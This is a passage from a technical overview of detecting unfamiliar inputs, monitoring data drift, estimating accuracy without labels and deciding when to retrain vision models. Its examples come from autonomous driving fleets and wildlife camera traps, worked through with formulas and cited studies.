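When Li and colleagues trained a model to be uncertain about unfamiliar images, it detected new classes better on most tests, but its accuracy on familiar classes with a changed appearance fell by more than 10%. A car's perception model should recognise pedestrians at night rather than flag every night frame as unfamiliar. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark of nearly 40 detection methods, found that all of them had serious difficulty when the same test included both new classes and familiar classes with a changed appearance.

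### How many unfamiliar images get through

Results depend heavily on what the unfamiliar images show. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 scores for detecting unfamiliar images on a strong ImageNet classifier, with each threshold set to pass 95% of familiar images. With the best score for each dataset, the share of unfamiliar images that passed ranged from 1.2% for a set of plants to 65.0% for the paper's new dataset. An engineer would do somewhat worse, because they would have to choose a score before knowing which unfamiliar images will appear.

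The new dataset is deliberately extreme. It consists of 655 ImageNet test images that people had wrongly assigned to one of the 1,000 classes. For example, a Denison barb, a small fish, was labelled as an electric ray. The images come from the same collection as the familiar ones, so a detector can't use differences in photographic style to tell them apart.

Vision-language models did better when they could also compare each image with names of things outside the 1,000 classes. The best model missed 51.3% of the unfamiliar images when given about 19,600 names suggested by a language model, but only 6.0% when given the correct names. Its features were good enough to tell the objects apart, but someone had to supply the right names. Broad training also does not replace relevant data. In *ICONIC-444* (2026), a benchmark of industrial images, detectors based on CLIP generally did worse than specialised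 ones on a task with almonds.

### When detection can be learned at all

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked whether any algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. They call detection learnable if, as training data grows, a single algorithm's error approaches the lowest that its class of models can achieve, whichever permitted distribution it faces.

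If every distribution is permitted, no class of models that can both accept and flag inputs is guaranteed to learn to detect unfamiliar ones, because familiar and unfamiliar inputs can overlap. Suppose grey smudges make up 10% of familiar images and 50% of unfamiliar ones, and a fraction α of all images are unfamiliar. Flagging smudges misclassifies 0.1(1 − α) of all images, and accepting them misclassifies 0.5α. Flagging is better only if α is above one-sixth, but the training set contains no unfamiliar images and so provides no information about α.

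Fang and colleagues proved that detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. In that case, fully connected networks can learn detection only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that meeting it is of little practical help. More usefully, they showed that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images clearly differ from familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that no single algorithm will work everywhere. Their follow-up, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves similar limits for AUC, which does not depend on α.

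Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) are more optimistic in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They show that detection is learnable if every unfamiliar input lies more than a known distance τ from all familiar ones. A detector can then accept anything within τ of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it wrongly flags familiar ones less often as the training set grows. Nobody knows a suitable τ for road scenes, and mislabelled lookalikes such as the barb suggest that the gap is very small for some objects.

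### Ten thousand flags a day

Suppose a detector checks a million familiar frames a day and wrongly flags 1% of them, or 10,000. If 100 unfamiliar frames also arrive and the detector catches 80, fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each flag would need 28 hours to review one day's flags. At the threshold that passes 95% of familiar frames, the detector would raise 50,000 false flags a day.

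The number of false flags a system can tolerate depends on how it responds to them. If one frame in a hundred is falsely flagged, a car that processes ten frames a second gets a false flag about every ten seconds on average, so it can't slow down for each one. It could wait for several flags in a row, but this delays its response to real hazards and doesn't filter out false flags that persist, such as those caused by a puddle that stays in view. False flags must be even rarer if the system hands control to a person, because the person needs time to understand the scene.

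A system that sorts wildlife photographs can abstain on an image and leave it for a person to label later. If staff can check 500 images a day, engineers can set the threshold to flag the 500 most unusual. Saving flagged images for later labelling tolerates the most errors. In the example, unfamiliar frames are about 80 times as common among the flagged frames as in the whole stream, so the flagged frames are a good source of new training data even though over 99% of the flags are false.

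Hodge and colleagues recommend choosing these responses during system design and specifying a detector's error rates rather than asking for a "robust" detector.

### Noticing that a stream has changed

A gradual change can be obvious across thousands of images although no single image looks strange. A two-sample test compares a reference batch, such as features from last month's images, with a recent batch. One common measure is the maximum mean discrepancy:

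MMD² = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b)

Here, a and a′ come from the reference batch, and b and b′ come from the recent one. The function k measures similarity, from near 0 for very different features to 1 for identical ones. If both batches come from the same distribution, images are about as similar across batches as within them, and the result is close to zero.

Software can set the alarm threshold by pooling the images, then splitting them at random into two batches and recomputing the measure, perhaps 999 times. The test raises an alarm if the real result is in the top 1%. The false-alarm rate is about 1% if the images are independent. Consecutive video frames are not independent, and images from one sunny afternoon will differ from those from a whole month even if nothing has changed in the long run.

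Lowering a test's false-alarm rate means it takes longer to detect a real change. Suppose a change raises one feature by a tenth of its standard deviation, and a one-sided test compares the feature's recent average with a well-known long-run average. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the test needs about 1,300 independent images to detect the change 90% of the time. At 0.01%, it needs about 2,500. If the test runs every hour, it would raise about 88 false alarms a year at the 1% rate and about one a year at the 0.01% rate.

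When labels are available, engineers can monitor errors directly. ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, keeps a window of recent outcomes, with 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. It tries different ways to split the window into an older part with n₀ outcomes and a newer part with n₁. If the two error rates differ by more than ε, it reports a change and drops old outcomes:

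ε = √[ln(4n/δ) / 2m], where n = n₀ + n₁ and 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

A smaller δ means fewer false alarms but slower detection. Suppose the window holds 9,000 outcomes with a 5% error rate, and the rate then jumps to 15%. ADWIN needs about 830 new labelled outcomes to detect the change with δ = 0.01, and about 1,110 with δ = 0.0001. Detecting a jump to 10% takes about 4,700 with δ = 0.01. A variant that accounts for the variance detects changes sooner when errors are rare.

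ADWIN cannot raise an alarm until the images are labeled, so if staff label them three weeks late, any alarm will be at least three weeks late. If staff check only what the system reports, the record will include its false positives but none of its misses.

### Changed inputs and lost accuracy

An alarm that the inputs have changed doesn't mean that accuracy has fallen. Suppose a detector's score changes by 0.01 for each unit of brightness and by 2 for each unit of contrast. A 10-unit drop in brightness then moves the score by only 0.1, while a half-unit drop in contrast moves it by 1. A test on the images could easily detect the harmless change in brightness first.

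Landers (2026), in *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift*, turns this idea into a bound for a model that stays fixed while its inputs drift:

Var(r) ≤ (β²T/π²) ∫₀ᵀ E‖J·v‖² dt

Var(r) is how much the model's expected loss r varies over a period of length T. The vector v gives the speed and direction in which the inputs change, J is the model's sensitivity to each part of the input, and β limits how much a change in the model's score can change the loss. If the inputs move only in directions that don't affect the score, J·v is zero and the expected loss stays constant. The bound assumes that the loss changes only through the score, and Landers adds a term for cases where it doesn't. Because the bound is an upper limit, it can rule out large swings in the loss but can't show that drift has done harm.

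Accuracy can also fall with little or no visible change in the inputs, as it did at the building site that began to require vests. When a rare case becomes more common, accuracy can fall although few of the inputs change. If frames showing wheelchair users after dark go from one in 1,000 to one in 100, a model that misses them all loses 0.9 percentage points of accuracy, while 99% of the frames look as they did before.

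### Confidence as an estimate of accuracy

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Engineers could estimate the accuracy of a perfectly calibrated model by averaging its confidence on new images, without any labels. The usual measure of how far a model falls short sorts its predictions into groups by confidence:

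calibration error = Σ_j (n_j / n) × |accuracy_j − average confidence_j|

where n_j is the number of predictions in group j.

Earlier studies found that neural networks were overconfident, and more so under distribution shift. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three newer designs, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, were underconfident on familiar ImageNet pictures. ConvNeXt was more accurate than an older vision transformer (86.2% versus 81.8%) but had a higher calibration error (0.094 versus 0.038).

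Under shift, confidence rose relative to accuracy in all the models. This made the older ones more overconfident but brought most of the newer ones closer to calibration or made them slightly overconfident. Only ConvNeXt stayed underconfident under severe shift. On ImageNetV2, calibration error fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer models and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones. The newer models also became less accurate, and their calibration improved partly by luck, because the drop in accuracy offset their original underconfidence.

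Correcting the underconfidence can remove this protection. Temperature scaling divides every logit by a constant fitted on familiar images, which changes the confidence but not the chosen class. It cut ConvNeXt's calibration error on familiar images from 0.094 to 0.016, but on the most heavily corrupted images it left EVA's error 0.034 higher than without scaling. The pattern also did not hold for medical images. After Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned the models on skin images, calibration worsened with shift in every design, including ConvNeXt. They attribute the better behaviour on ImageNet to training on vast numbers of similar pictures.

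Average thresholded confidence estimates a model's accuracy on new, unlabelled images, and it doesn't need the model to be calibrated. Engineers take labelled held-out images and choose a confidence threshold so that the share of images above it equals the model's accuracy. If the model is right on 90% of them, they might find that 90% have confidence above 0.7. They then count how many of the new images exceed 0.7. If 78% do, the estimated accuracy is 78%. The estimate is good only if the share of images above the threshold falls about as much as accuracy does.

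Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets with 1,444 trained models. For each dataset they ranked the models by estimated and by actual accuracy and computed the correlation between the rankings, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The table gives results for average thresholded confidence and for "agreement", which estimates accuracy from how often different models give the same answer:

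| Dataset | Thresholded confidence | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Satellite images, new years and regions | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Wildlife cameras (iWildCam) | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Tissue slides from other hospitals | 0.30 | −0.64 |
| Hair colour, blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Chest X-rays, women who are ill | 0.05 | −0.53 |

The ten methods did best on artificial corruptions, which earlier studies had relied on most. None reached a correlation of 0.7 on either wildlife-camera dataset.

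The methods did worst on subgroups where a cue points to the wrong answer. In the hair-colour dataset, most blond people in the training images are women. Models learn to use sex as a cue and then confidently classify blond men as not blond. These are the errors the methods should reveal. One method, which compares predicted labels with the class mix in held-out data, had correlations of −0.83 for blond men and −0.85 for the X-ray subgroup, so it tended to rank the worst models highest.

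To check whether small group size was itself the problem, Yu and colleagues also tested single categories of a dataset without such strong cues. The average correlation for five methods was between 0.64 and 0.79. This supports their explanation, but the exact correlations for the difficult subgroups are uncertain because each comes from 30 models, which are five random repeats of only six training set-ups.

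The rankings also don't show whether an estimate of 78% is close to the truth. A method that overestimated every model's accuracy by 20 points would still get a perfect correlation. Correct rankings are enough for choosing among models, but not for deciding whether the one in use is still safe.

Engineers can often answer that question better by labelling a small sample. If a model is about 90% accurate, labelling 400 randomly chosen images measures its accuracy to within about three percentage points, whatever kind of shift has occurred. The sample will probably contain few or no images of a condition that appears in one frame in 1,000, so engineers also need to label images picked out by flags or by a search for that condition.

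## The retraining cycle, step by step

Once a developer knows that a model fails on some kind of case, the usual remedy is to train it on more such cases and release a new version. The retraining cycle is the repeated sequence of monitoring, collecting, labelling, training, testing and releasing. In the version that Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes, software flags driving that could be better and automatic labellers categorise the relevant data. The retrained models then go through simulation and a safety review. In more detail, a typical cycle looks like this:

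| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who or what decides | What limits speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observe failures | Driving logs, complaints | Cases the system handled badly | Automated screening, then engineers | How often the failure happens |
| Search | One failure and an archive | Similar cases | A search tool and a check on its results | How many examples exist |
| Label | Unlabelled cases | Cases with correct answers | A selection rule, then annotators | Annotators' hours |
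| Choose the mix | Old and new labelled cases | A weight for each kind of case | Engineers | Trial training runs |
| Train | The mix, often the previous model | A candidate model | The training procedure | Computing power |
| Test | The candidate, old and new test cases | A comparison with the current release | The people responsible for each test | Simulation time, scarce test cases |
| Release in stages | An approved candidate | The new version on part of the fleet, then all of it | Senior managers | Miles driven by the first cars |
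| Monitor | Logs from the new version | New failures, or a decision to suspend service | A field-safety team | How soon someone recognises a problem |

In May 2026, Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance and self-driving systems, published a more detailed account of the early steps. *Driving The Long Tail* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes Meteor, an in-house software agent that looks for patterns in a model's mistakes. Mobileye is describing its own product, and it gives examples of what Meteor finds but no error rates from before and after retraining. The account is therefore evidence of how such a cycle can work, but not of how well Mobileye's works.

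### From one failure to many similar cases

Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) reports daily uploads from more than 8 million vehicles. A vision-language model makes the archive searchable by writing a description of about 120 words for each clip, scoring the clip for qualities such as visibility and rarity, and recording the weather and road type. The archive also holds embeddings (lists of numbers that place similar images close together) for whole clips, single frames and individual objects.

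Meteor starts from a training example that the current model gets wrong and proposes a cause. In one published example, the proposed cause was that the model scores people too low when something hides their head or legs. Meteor then wrote five search queries, including "torso visible, no legs" and "feet hidden by car hood", ranked the results and ran the current model on the most informative ones. It accepts a proposed cause if the model's loss on the retrieved cases is significantly higher than its average loss.

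Suppose a detector misses 2% of pedestrians overall, and the queries return 400 partly hidden pedestrians. At that rate, it would miss about 8 of them. If it misses 40, the difference is very unlikely to be chance. If it misses 9, the original failure was probably a one-off or a labelling error, and Mobileye doesn't train against those.

Passing this check doesn't prove that the proposed cause is correct, because the 400 pedestrians might also be farther away than usual or in darker scenes. An agent that checks 1,000 wrong hypotheses at the usual 5% significance level will accept about 50 of them by chance. The search may also miss relevant cases. In tests by Embacher and colleagues, even the best text search did poorly at finding rare road objects.

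Meteor starts with labelled examples, so it can find mistakes the model made with high confidence. Nobody has labels for most of what a fleet records, so Waymo screens its logs with a model called the Critic, which examines millions of road miles a week. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that the Critic, the driving software and the simulator all derive from the same foundation model. If that model has never learned to recognise some hazard, the Critic could miss the driving software's mistakes in handling it. Waymo also uses feedback from riders and communities, which doesn't have this weakness.

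When the archive contains too few examples, Mobileye generates more with a simulator called Genario. It recreates a failure as a synthetic scene, then varies the lighting, the weather and the position of the obstacle. The team doesn't have to wait for rare events to recur, but it still needs real examples to check that the improvement carries over to real cameras.

### Choosing what to label

Labelling is slow. At one minute per image, 10,000 images take 167 hours. Active learning reduces the work by letting the current model help choose which images people label. The simplest version picks the images on which the model is least certain, but on a street most uncertain objects still belong to common classes, because there are so many of them. *Box-Level Class-Balanced Sampling for Active Object Detection* (2025) corrects for this by dividing uncertainty by class frequency. In outline, the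 priority of a candidate object b is

priority(b) = u(b) / f(c)

where u(b) is the model's uncertainty about the object and f(c) is the estimated share of objects that belong to its class c. A possible person with an uncertainty of 0.6, in a class that makes up 40% of objects, gets a priority of 1.5. A possible boat with an uncertainty of only 0.3, in a class that makes up 3%, gets 10, so annotators label the boat first.

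In this method, people label individual objects rather than whole images. Training would otherwise treat every unlabelled object as background and teach the detector to ignore it, so the method fills the gaps with pseudo-labels, which are the detector's own predictions. These are good enough for common classes such as people, which the detector already finds reliably, but poor for rare classes, which is another reason for annotators to focus on those.

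Active learning usually proceeds in rounds. *Learnability-Driven Submodular Optimization for Active Roadside 3D Detection* (2026) describes a typical scheme for roadside cameras. In each round, software selects a fixed number of images, people label them, and the detector trains on everything labelled so far, starting from its previous version. Because crowded images take longer to label, the scheme also caps the total number of labelled objects. Using many small rounds lets each selection reflect the model's latest training, but the process takes longer because each round requires another training run.

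Selecting data by uncertainty misses examples the model gets wrong with high confidence, so teams also need to label a random sample and known failures like those Meteor starts from.

### Changing the training mix

If engineers simply add 400 new examples to a training set of 10 million, they may have almost no effect. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose a rare case makes up a fraction p of the training examples, and training takes T steps with one example each. The rare case appears about pT times, and each appearance moves the model's parameters in the right direction. The other steps also disturb those parameters, because common examples often have more than one acceptable answer and the data records only one. These disturbances point in random directions and partly cancel, so they add up only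 to about √(T/d), where d is the number of dimensions of the input. The model learns the rare case once the signal exceeds the noise:

pT > √(T/d), or T > 1 / (d·p²)

A case that is ten times rarer therefore takes a hundred times as many steps. For the heavy power-law tail with s = 1.25, cutting the error tenfold then takes 10 billion times as much data, which is the square of the 100,000 times needed to cut the unseen share tenfold.

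The proof concerns a small network and an artificial dataset in which 90% of examples have a label chosen by coin toss. This setup resembles learning to drive by imitation, where steering left or right around an obstacle may be equally good. It is less like perception, where a pedestrian is usually either there or not, so rarity probably hurts a detector less.

Engineers can strengthen the signal by showing the model rare cases more often or by giving them more weight in the loss. A common rule for K classes is

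weighted loss = (1/n) Σ_i w_c(i) · ℓ_i, with w_c = n / (K·n_c)

where ℓ_i is the loss on example i, c(i) is its class, n_c is the number of examples in class c and n is the total. With 99,000 cars and 1,000 wheelchairs, each car gets a weight of about 0.5 and each wheelchair a weight of 50, so the two classes count equally.

With these weights, a mislabelled wheelchair does about a hundred times as much damage as a mislabelled car. The weights also raise wheelchair scores. A model trained as if half of all objects were wheelchairs will give an ambiguous shape a wheelchair score near 0.5, even if 99 in 100 such shapes on the road are something else. Engineers have to correct the scores or reset the threshold, or false alarms will rise.

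Classes are also too coarse for many failures. Partly hidden pedestrians belong to the same class as fully visible ones, so class weights do nothing for them. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose to minimise the loss on the worst scenario instead:

min over θ of max over s of E[ℓ(f_θ(x), y)], with (x, y) drawn from G(s)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, s is a scenario that Meteor can describe in words, and G(s) supplies real or generated examples of it. The idea comes from boosting, a technique from the 1990s that repeatedly gives more weight to the examples a model gets wrong. Ordinary boosting can keep adding weight to a single mislabelled example. Averaging within each scenario limits this, since one mislabelled frame among 1,000 gets only a thousandth of the scenario's weight.

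This is a form of the worst-group training that Gourabathina and colleagues analysed, and it has the same weakness when the list of groups is incomplete. Meteor can extend the list automatically, but only with failures it can describe in words.

### Testing and staged release

The team should keep some of the cases it finds out of training so it can compare the old and new models on them. Suppose it holds back 100 of the 400 partly hidden pedestrians, and the old model misses 10 while the new one misses 2. That is encouraging, but with only 100 cases the new model's true miss rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. Clips from the same drive need to stay on the same side of the split, or the test will contain near-copies of the training data. The team also has to rerun its older tests, because an update can introduce regressions (errors in cases the previous version handled correctly).

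Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe twelve criteria that their employer, Waymo, uses to decide whether a new release is ready. One compares the car with a reference model of an attentive driver on how well each avoids collisions in staged conflicts. Another compares the release's predicted crash rates with those of human drivers and earlier releases. Others cover cybersecurity, traffic rules and cars that stop where they shouldn't.

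Each criterion has an owner who writes a report on the candidate. A steering committee of senior leaders weighs the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a Safety Board makes the decision. No formula combines the twelve results, and no criterion automatically outranks the others, although single events have blocked releases. The paper doesn't include the targets, so outsiders can't check how strict they are.

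The board also decides how to release the software. It can roll out the new version gradually, cap the fleet's total mileage, split that mileage between cities, and exclude conditions such as dense fog from the operating domain. Favarò and colleagues treat these limits as part of managing risk, because the harm from an unknown fault depends on how far the cars drive before someone notices it.

A staged release reveals common faults much sooner than rare ones. For example, a company that provides 500,000 rides a week might release a fix for a failure that occurs once in every 100,000 rides. If it updates 5% of its cars, they will provide 25,000 rides a week. At the old failure rate, they would average one failure every four weeks, so two weeks without a failure would be very little evidence that the fix works. If the update instead made the failure 20 times as common, the same cars would average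 about five failures a week.

### Retraining as a cost problem

Many teams retrain on a fixed schedule or whenever a drift alarm goes off. *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026) points out that a fixed schedule can trigger an update too early, which wastes computing and testing, or too late, after stale predictions have accumulated. Katz (2026) argues in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* that a team should retrain when the expected cost of keeping the old model exceeds the cost of replacing it.

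Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, turn this into a formula. Let c be the cost of one retraining, e the cost of one error and N the number of predictions per period. If a team retrains r times over T periods, and err(t) is the error rate in period t of whichever model is then in use, the expected total cost is

C = eN · [α·r + Σ_t err(t)], where α = c / (eN)

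The ratio α expresses the cost of retraining in units of error rate. Suppose a system classifies 100,000 images a month, each error costs $1 and retraining costs $20,000, so α is 0.2. Suppose the error rate also rises by one percentage point for every month since the last training. Over a year without retraining, the added errors cost $78,000. Retraining once, in month six, cuts that to $36,000, for a total of $56,000 including the retraining. Retraining twice brings the total to $62,000, and retraining every month costs $240,000. One update is therefore the cheapest option, but if retraining cost $50,000, it would be cheaper not to retrain at all that year.

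Regol and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the best number of retrainings:

r ≤ T − √(α/L)

L is the most the error rate in any period can change when the model is trained on one more period of data. In the example L is 0.01, so the limit is seven, well above the true optimum of one. The formula is more useful for ruling out retraining altogether, which it does here if one update costs more than $121,000.

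In practice nobody knows the future error rates, so Regol and colleagues forecast them with a simple regression on the records of earlier models, typically 10 to 20 at most. The regression predicts how the current model and possible replacements will perform in later periods, with a margin of uncertainty. The method then compares the total cost with and without retraining, using the 95th percentile as a pessimistic estimate for both, and chooses the option with the lower estimate.

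The method was tested on seven datasets, including one of wildlife-camera images, and its cost was added up over a range of values of α. On the wildlife images, its total cost was 3.05, compared with 3.74 for the best alternative and 2.50 for a schedule chosen with perfect knowledge of the future. These figures come from only three trials. The method had the lowest cost on six of the seven datasets. An earlier cost-aware method called CARA did slightly better on the seventh, which covered flight delays.

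The results on electricity prices show the weakness of drift alarms. ADWIN, the error-monitoring method from the previous section, ignores the cost of retraining, so it triggered about one retraining per trial whether α was 0.1 or 0.9. The forecasting method retrained 2.5 times on average when the cost was low and 0.1 times when it was high. It still retrained too rarely at low cost, where a schedule chosen with perfect foresight would have retrained 5.6 times and reached 83% accuracy instead of 75%. *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting* (2026) also warns that a detected change doesn't mean retraining will help, so it trains its trigger to predict future drops in performance.

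### Fixed schedules and triggers

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, August 2026) compared simple retraining schedules with triggers in 3,933 simulated runs. Each policy had a budget of 5, 10 or 20 retrainings, and each new model took effect after a delay. The periodic policy spaced its retrainings evenly. One reactive policy retrained when the recent error rate passed a threshold, and the other when the drift detector ADWIN raised an alarm. The models were linear classifiers, and the data were network traffic, loan records and artificial numbers, with no images.

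When the model stayed frozen between retrainings, average accuracy on the artificial data after the drift began was:

| Policy | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Periodic | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN alarm | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Periodic retraining clearly outperformed the reactive policies under abrupt and gradual drift. The reactive policies did better only under recurring drift, where the correct rule switched back and forth every 1,000 steps. That difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

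The error threshold wasted most of its retraining budget. It was set at a 27% error rate, only about three points above normal, and 66% to 77% of its retrainings came before the drift. Under gradual drift, the error rate rarely rose sharply enough to trigger ADWIN, which used only 30% of its budget.

The design also helped the periodic policy, because drift began halfway through each run, when a schedule spread over the run's known length always had about half its retraining budget left. A better-tuned threshold, or a rule that held some retrainings in reserve, might have narrowed the gap. The result is still good evidence that a drift alarm needs to outperform a fixed schedule before a team relies on it.

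When the model also made a small update after every example, no policy differed from another by a practically important amount in 54 comparisons, and never fully retraining worked as well as the other policies. But these updates required the correct label immediately after each prediction. A car's perception system gets no such labels, and a developer that tests every release can't let the model change after each frame. The results for frozen models are therefore more relevant to driving, although large image networks may behave differently from linear classifiers.

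Delays also reduced the number of updates. When each retraining took 520 steps but was scheduled every 500, the system skipped every second slot and completed about 10 of its 20 scheduled retrainings. Likewise, a developer that plans monthly releases but needs six weeks for each, and can't work on two at once, will finish one every two months.

A trigger can save money if it distinguishes between kinds of repair. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, compared policies on 1.35 million loans issued between 2007 and 2018, which again are not images. They assumed that retraining costs five units and recalibration, which adjusts the scores but leaves the model alone, costs one. Retraining every year for nine years cost 45 units. A policy that responded to the size of the drift and to signs of worse performance cost 12,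 about 73% less, with one retraining and two recalibrations. (Those add up to 7 units, so the total presumably includes the initial training.)

The cheaper policy's average AUC was 0.641, compared with 0.661 for yearly retraining and 0.608 for no updates, so it kept about three-fifths of the gain from yearly retraining. The 73% figure depends on the assumed costs and leaves out the cost of the additional errors. Rahman and Tabassum also chose the policy's drift thresholds on the same nine years they used to evaluate it, so a team that had to set them in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

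### Failures before the fix arrives

The length of a fleet's retraining cycle determines how many more times a known failure will happen. The invented company with 500,000 rides a week and one failure per 100,000 rides has about five failures a week, so about 30 will happen before a fix that takes six weeks arrives. Six weeks is realistic. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, filed with the US road-safety regulator, describes a Waymo car that passed a school bus too early on 22 September 2025, 44 days before the release that replaced the recalled software.

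Instead of waiting, the company can restrict the operating domain. Suppose all the failures happen in heavy rain, which affects 2% of rides, and the company stops driving in heavy rain three days after the first failure. About two failures happen in those three days, and the restriction prevents the other 28. The company gives up about 56,000 rides over the rest of the six weeks, or 2,000 for each failure prevented. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether the failure is an awkward stop or a collision.

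Restrictions can take effect within hours because they don't require a new model. After a driverless car drove into a flooded road on 20 April 2026, Waymo restricted operation the same day through weather controls and map changes, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo was still developing the final fix when it filed the report on 6 May. It could act quickly partly because it owns every affected car. A supplier whose systems run in other people's cars has less control over when and where those cars drive.

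A company can also start with a narrow restriction and widen it. EVwire reports that Waymo stopped freeway driving in Phoenix after its cars entered closed construction zones there, and that the company later stopped freeway driving everywhere but continued on surface streets. NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026) confirms that the freeway restriction was an interim measure while Waymo developed new software.

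This works only if the company can tell in advance where the failure is likely. Weather forecasts and maps identify flood-prone roads reasonably well, but no map shows where a parked car will hide a pedestrian's legs. For that kind of failure, the company can lower speeds or detection thresholds across the whole fleet, which means slower rides or more false alarms, or it can suspend service until the new model is ready.

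## How updates fail or cause new errors

A new model can be worse than the one it replaces, even when a team has collected relevant data and labelled it correctly. Wildlife cameras provide some of the clearest evidence, because ecologists have long records of dated, labelled images from fixed spots.

### Monthly updates at wildlife cameras

In March 2026, *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* introduced StreamTrap, a benchmark of 546 cameras, each with more than 1,000 usable images spanning at least six months. The researchers split each camera's record into periods of about 30 days. After each period, they trained a model on all the labelled images from that camera so far and tested it on images from the next period. An ecologist who updates a model every month must likewise use only labels from past images to prepare it for future ones.

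Every model started as BioCLIP 2, a foundation model for biological images that can classify more than 800,000 species. It received a list of the species expected at each camera. The accuracy score was an average over species, so a species with few images counted as much as a common one.

Without any training on a camera's own images, BioCLIP 2 exceeded 90% accuracy at 161 cameras and scored between 50% and 80% at another 162. Many sites therefore had plenty of room for improvement. The researchers then compared ways of updating the model at 20 cameras, chosen to cover the range from easy to difficult:

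| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| BioCLIP 2 without adaptation | 75.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning on all past images | 53.2% |
| Fine-tuning on all past images with the study's recipe | 82.2% |
| The same recipe, trained on images from every period | 90.4% |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy at all 20 cameras, in one case from 66.0% to 11.4%. The recipe did much better, but the last model in the table is not usable in practice because its training set includes images from the same periods as the test images.

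Even with the recipe, the updated model scored lower than the unadapted one at 5 of the 20 cameras, by 1.0 to 6.7 points. The benefit depended on how well BioCLIP 2 already performed. At the 12 cameras where it started above 73%, the average change was close to zero. At the other eight, where it started at about 70% or lower, the average gain was 16 points. Twenty cameras are too few to set a firm cut-off, but an ecologist with a model that already works well has good reason to be wary of updating it.

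### Scarce examples and changing sites

A wildlife camera records whatever walks past, so its training set is very uneven. On average, the two most common species made up about 71% of a camera's images. Together they had around 4,500 images, compared with 49 for the two rarest. A model can reduce its average loss on such a set by favouring the common species and memorising the few images of the rare ones.

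The mix of species also changes from one period to the next. The study measures this as

change = [1/(n − 1)] Σ_j Σ_c |p_j(c) − p_{j+1}(c)|

where n is the number of periods and p_j(c) is the share of images in period j that show species c. The result is 0 if the mix never changes and 2 if no species carries over from one period to the next. One camera scored 0.77, which means that about 39% of a typical month's images would have to show a different species to match the next month's mix. Another scored 0.12, or about 6%.

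The researchers trained models on images from every period to test whether change over time was the whole problem. Ordinary fine-tuning still did worse than no adaptation at 214 of the 546 cameras. Fine-tuning on scarce and uneven data can therefore make a model worse even when the training set covers the whole deployment.

The study's recipe has two parts. The first is a class-balanced loss called balanced softmax:

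loss = −log [n_y exp(f_y(x)) / Σ_c n_c exp(f_c(x))]

Here y is the correct species, f_c(x) is the model's logit for species c, and n_c is the number of training images of that species. Suppose a camera's training set has 900 images of deer and 100 of badgers, and the model gives a badger image equal logits for both species. Ordinary softmax gives "badger" a probability of 50%, but this loss gives it 10%, so training raises the badger logit more. The software leaves out the counts when it classifies new images, and the badger logit stays higher.

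The second part, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), limits how much fine-tuning can change the model. It leaves an original weight matrix W alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and B and A have rank 8, training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million. That leaves less capacity to memorise 49 pictures or to damage what the model has already learned.

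Neither the balanced loss nor low-rank adaptation helped much alone. In a test on 20 cameras with training images from every period, ordinary fine-tuning scored 85.9%, the balanced loss alone 85.1%, and low-rank adaptation alone 86.0%. The two together scored 90.3%, so a team that tried them one at a time would probably have discarded both.

### Deciding whether to update

An ecologist might hope to update a model for the first few months and then leave it alone. The researchers tested this at eight cameras with more than a year of images. They stopped updating the model at different points and measured its accuracy on later periods:

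| Share of periods used before freezing | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.2% | 73.1% | 77.8% | 82.7% | 84.9% |

The model frozen after the first quarter performed worse than one with no site training. Later updates more than made up for this, although the comparison is rough because models frozen at different points were tested on different periods.

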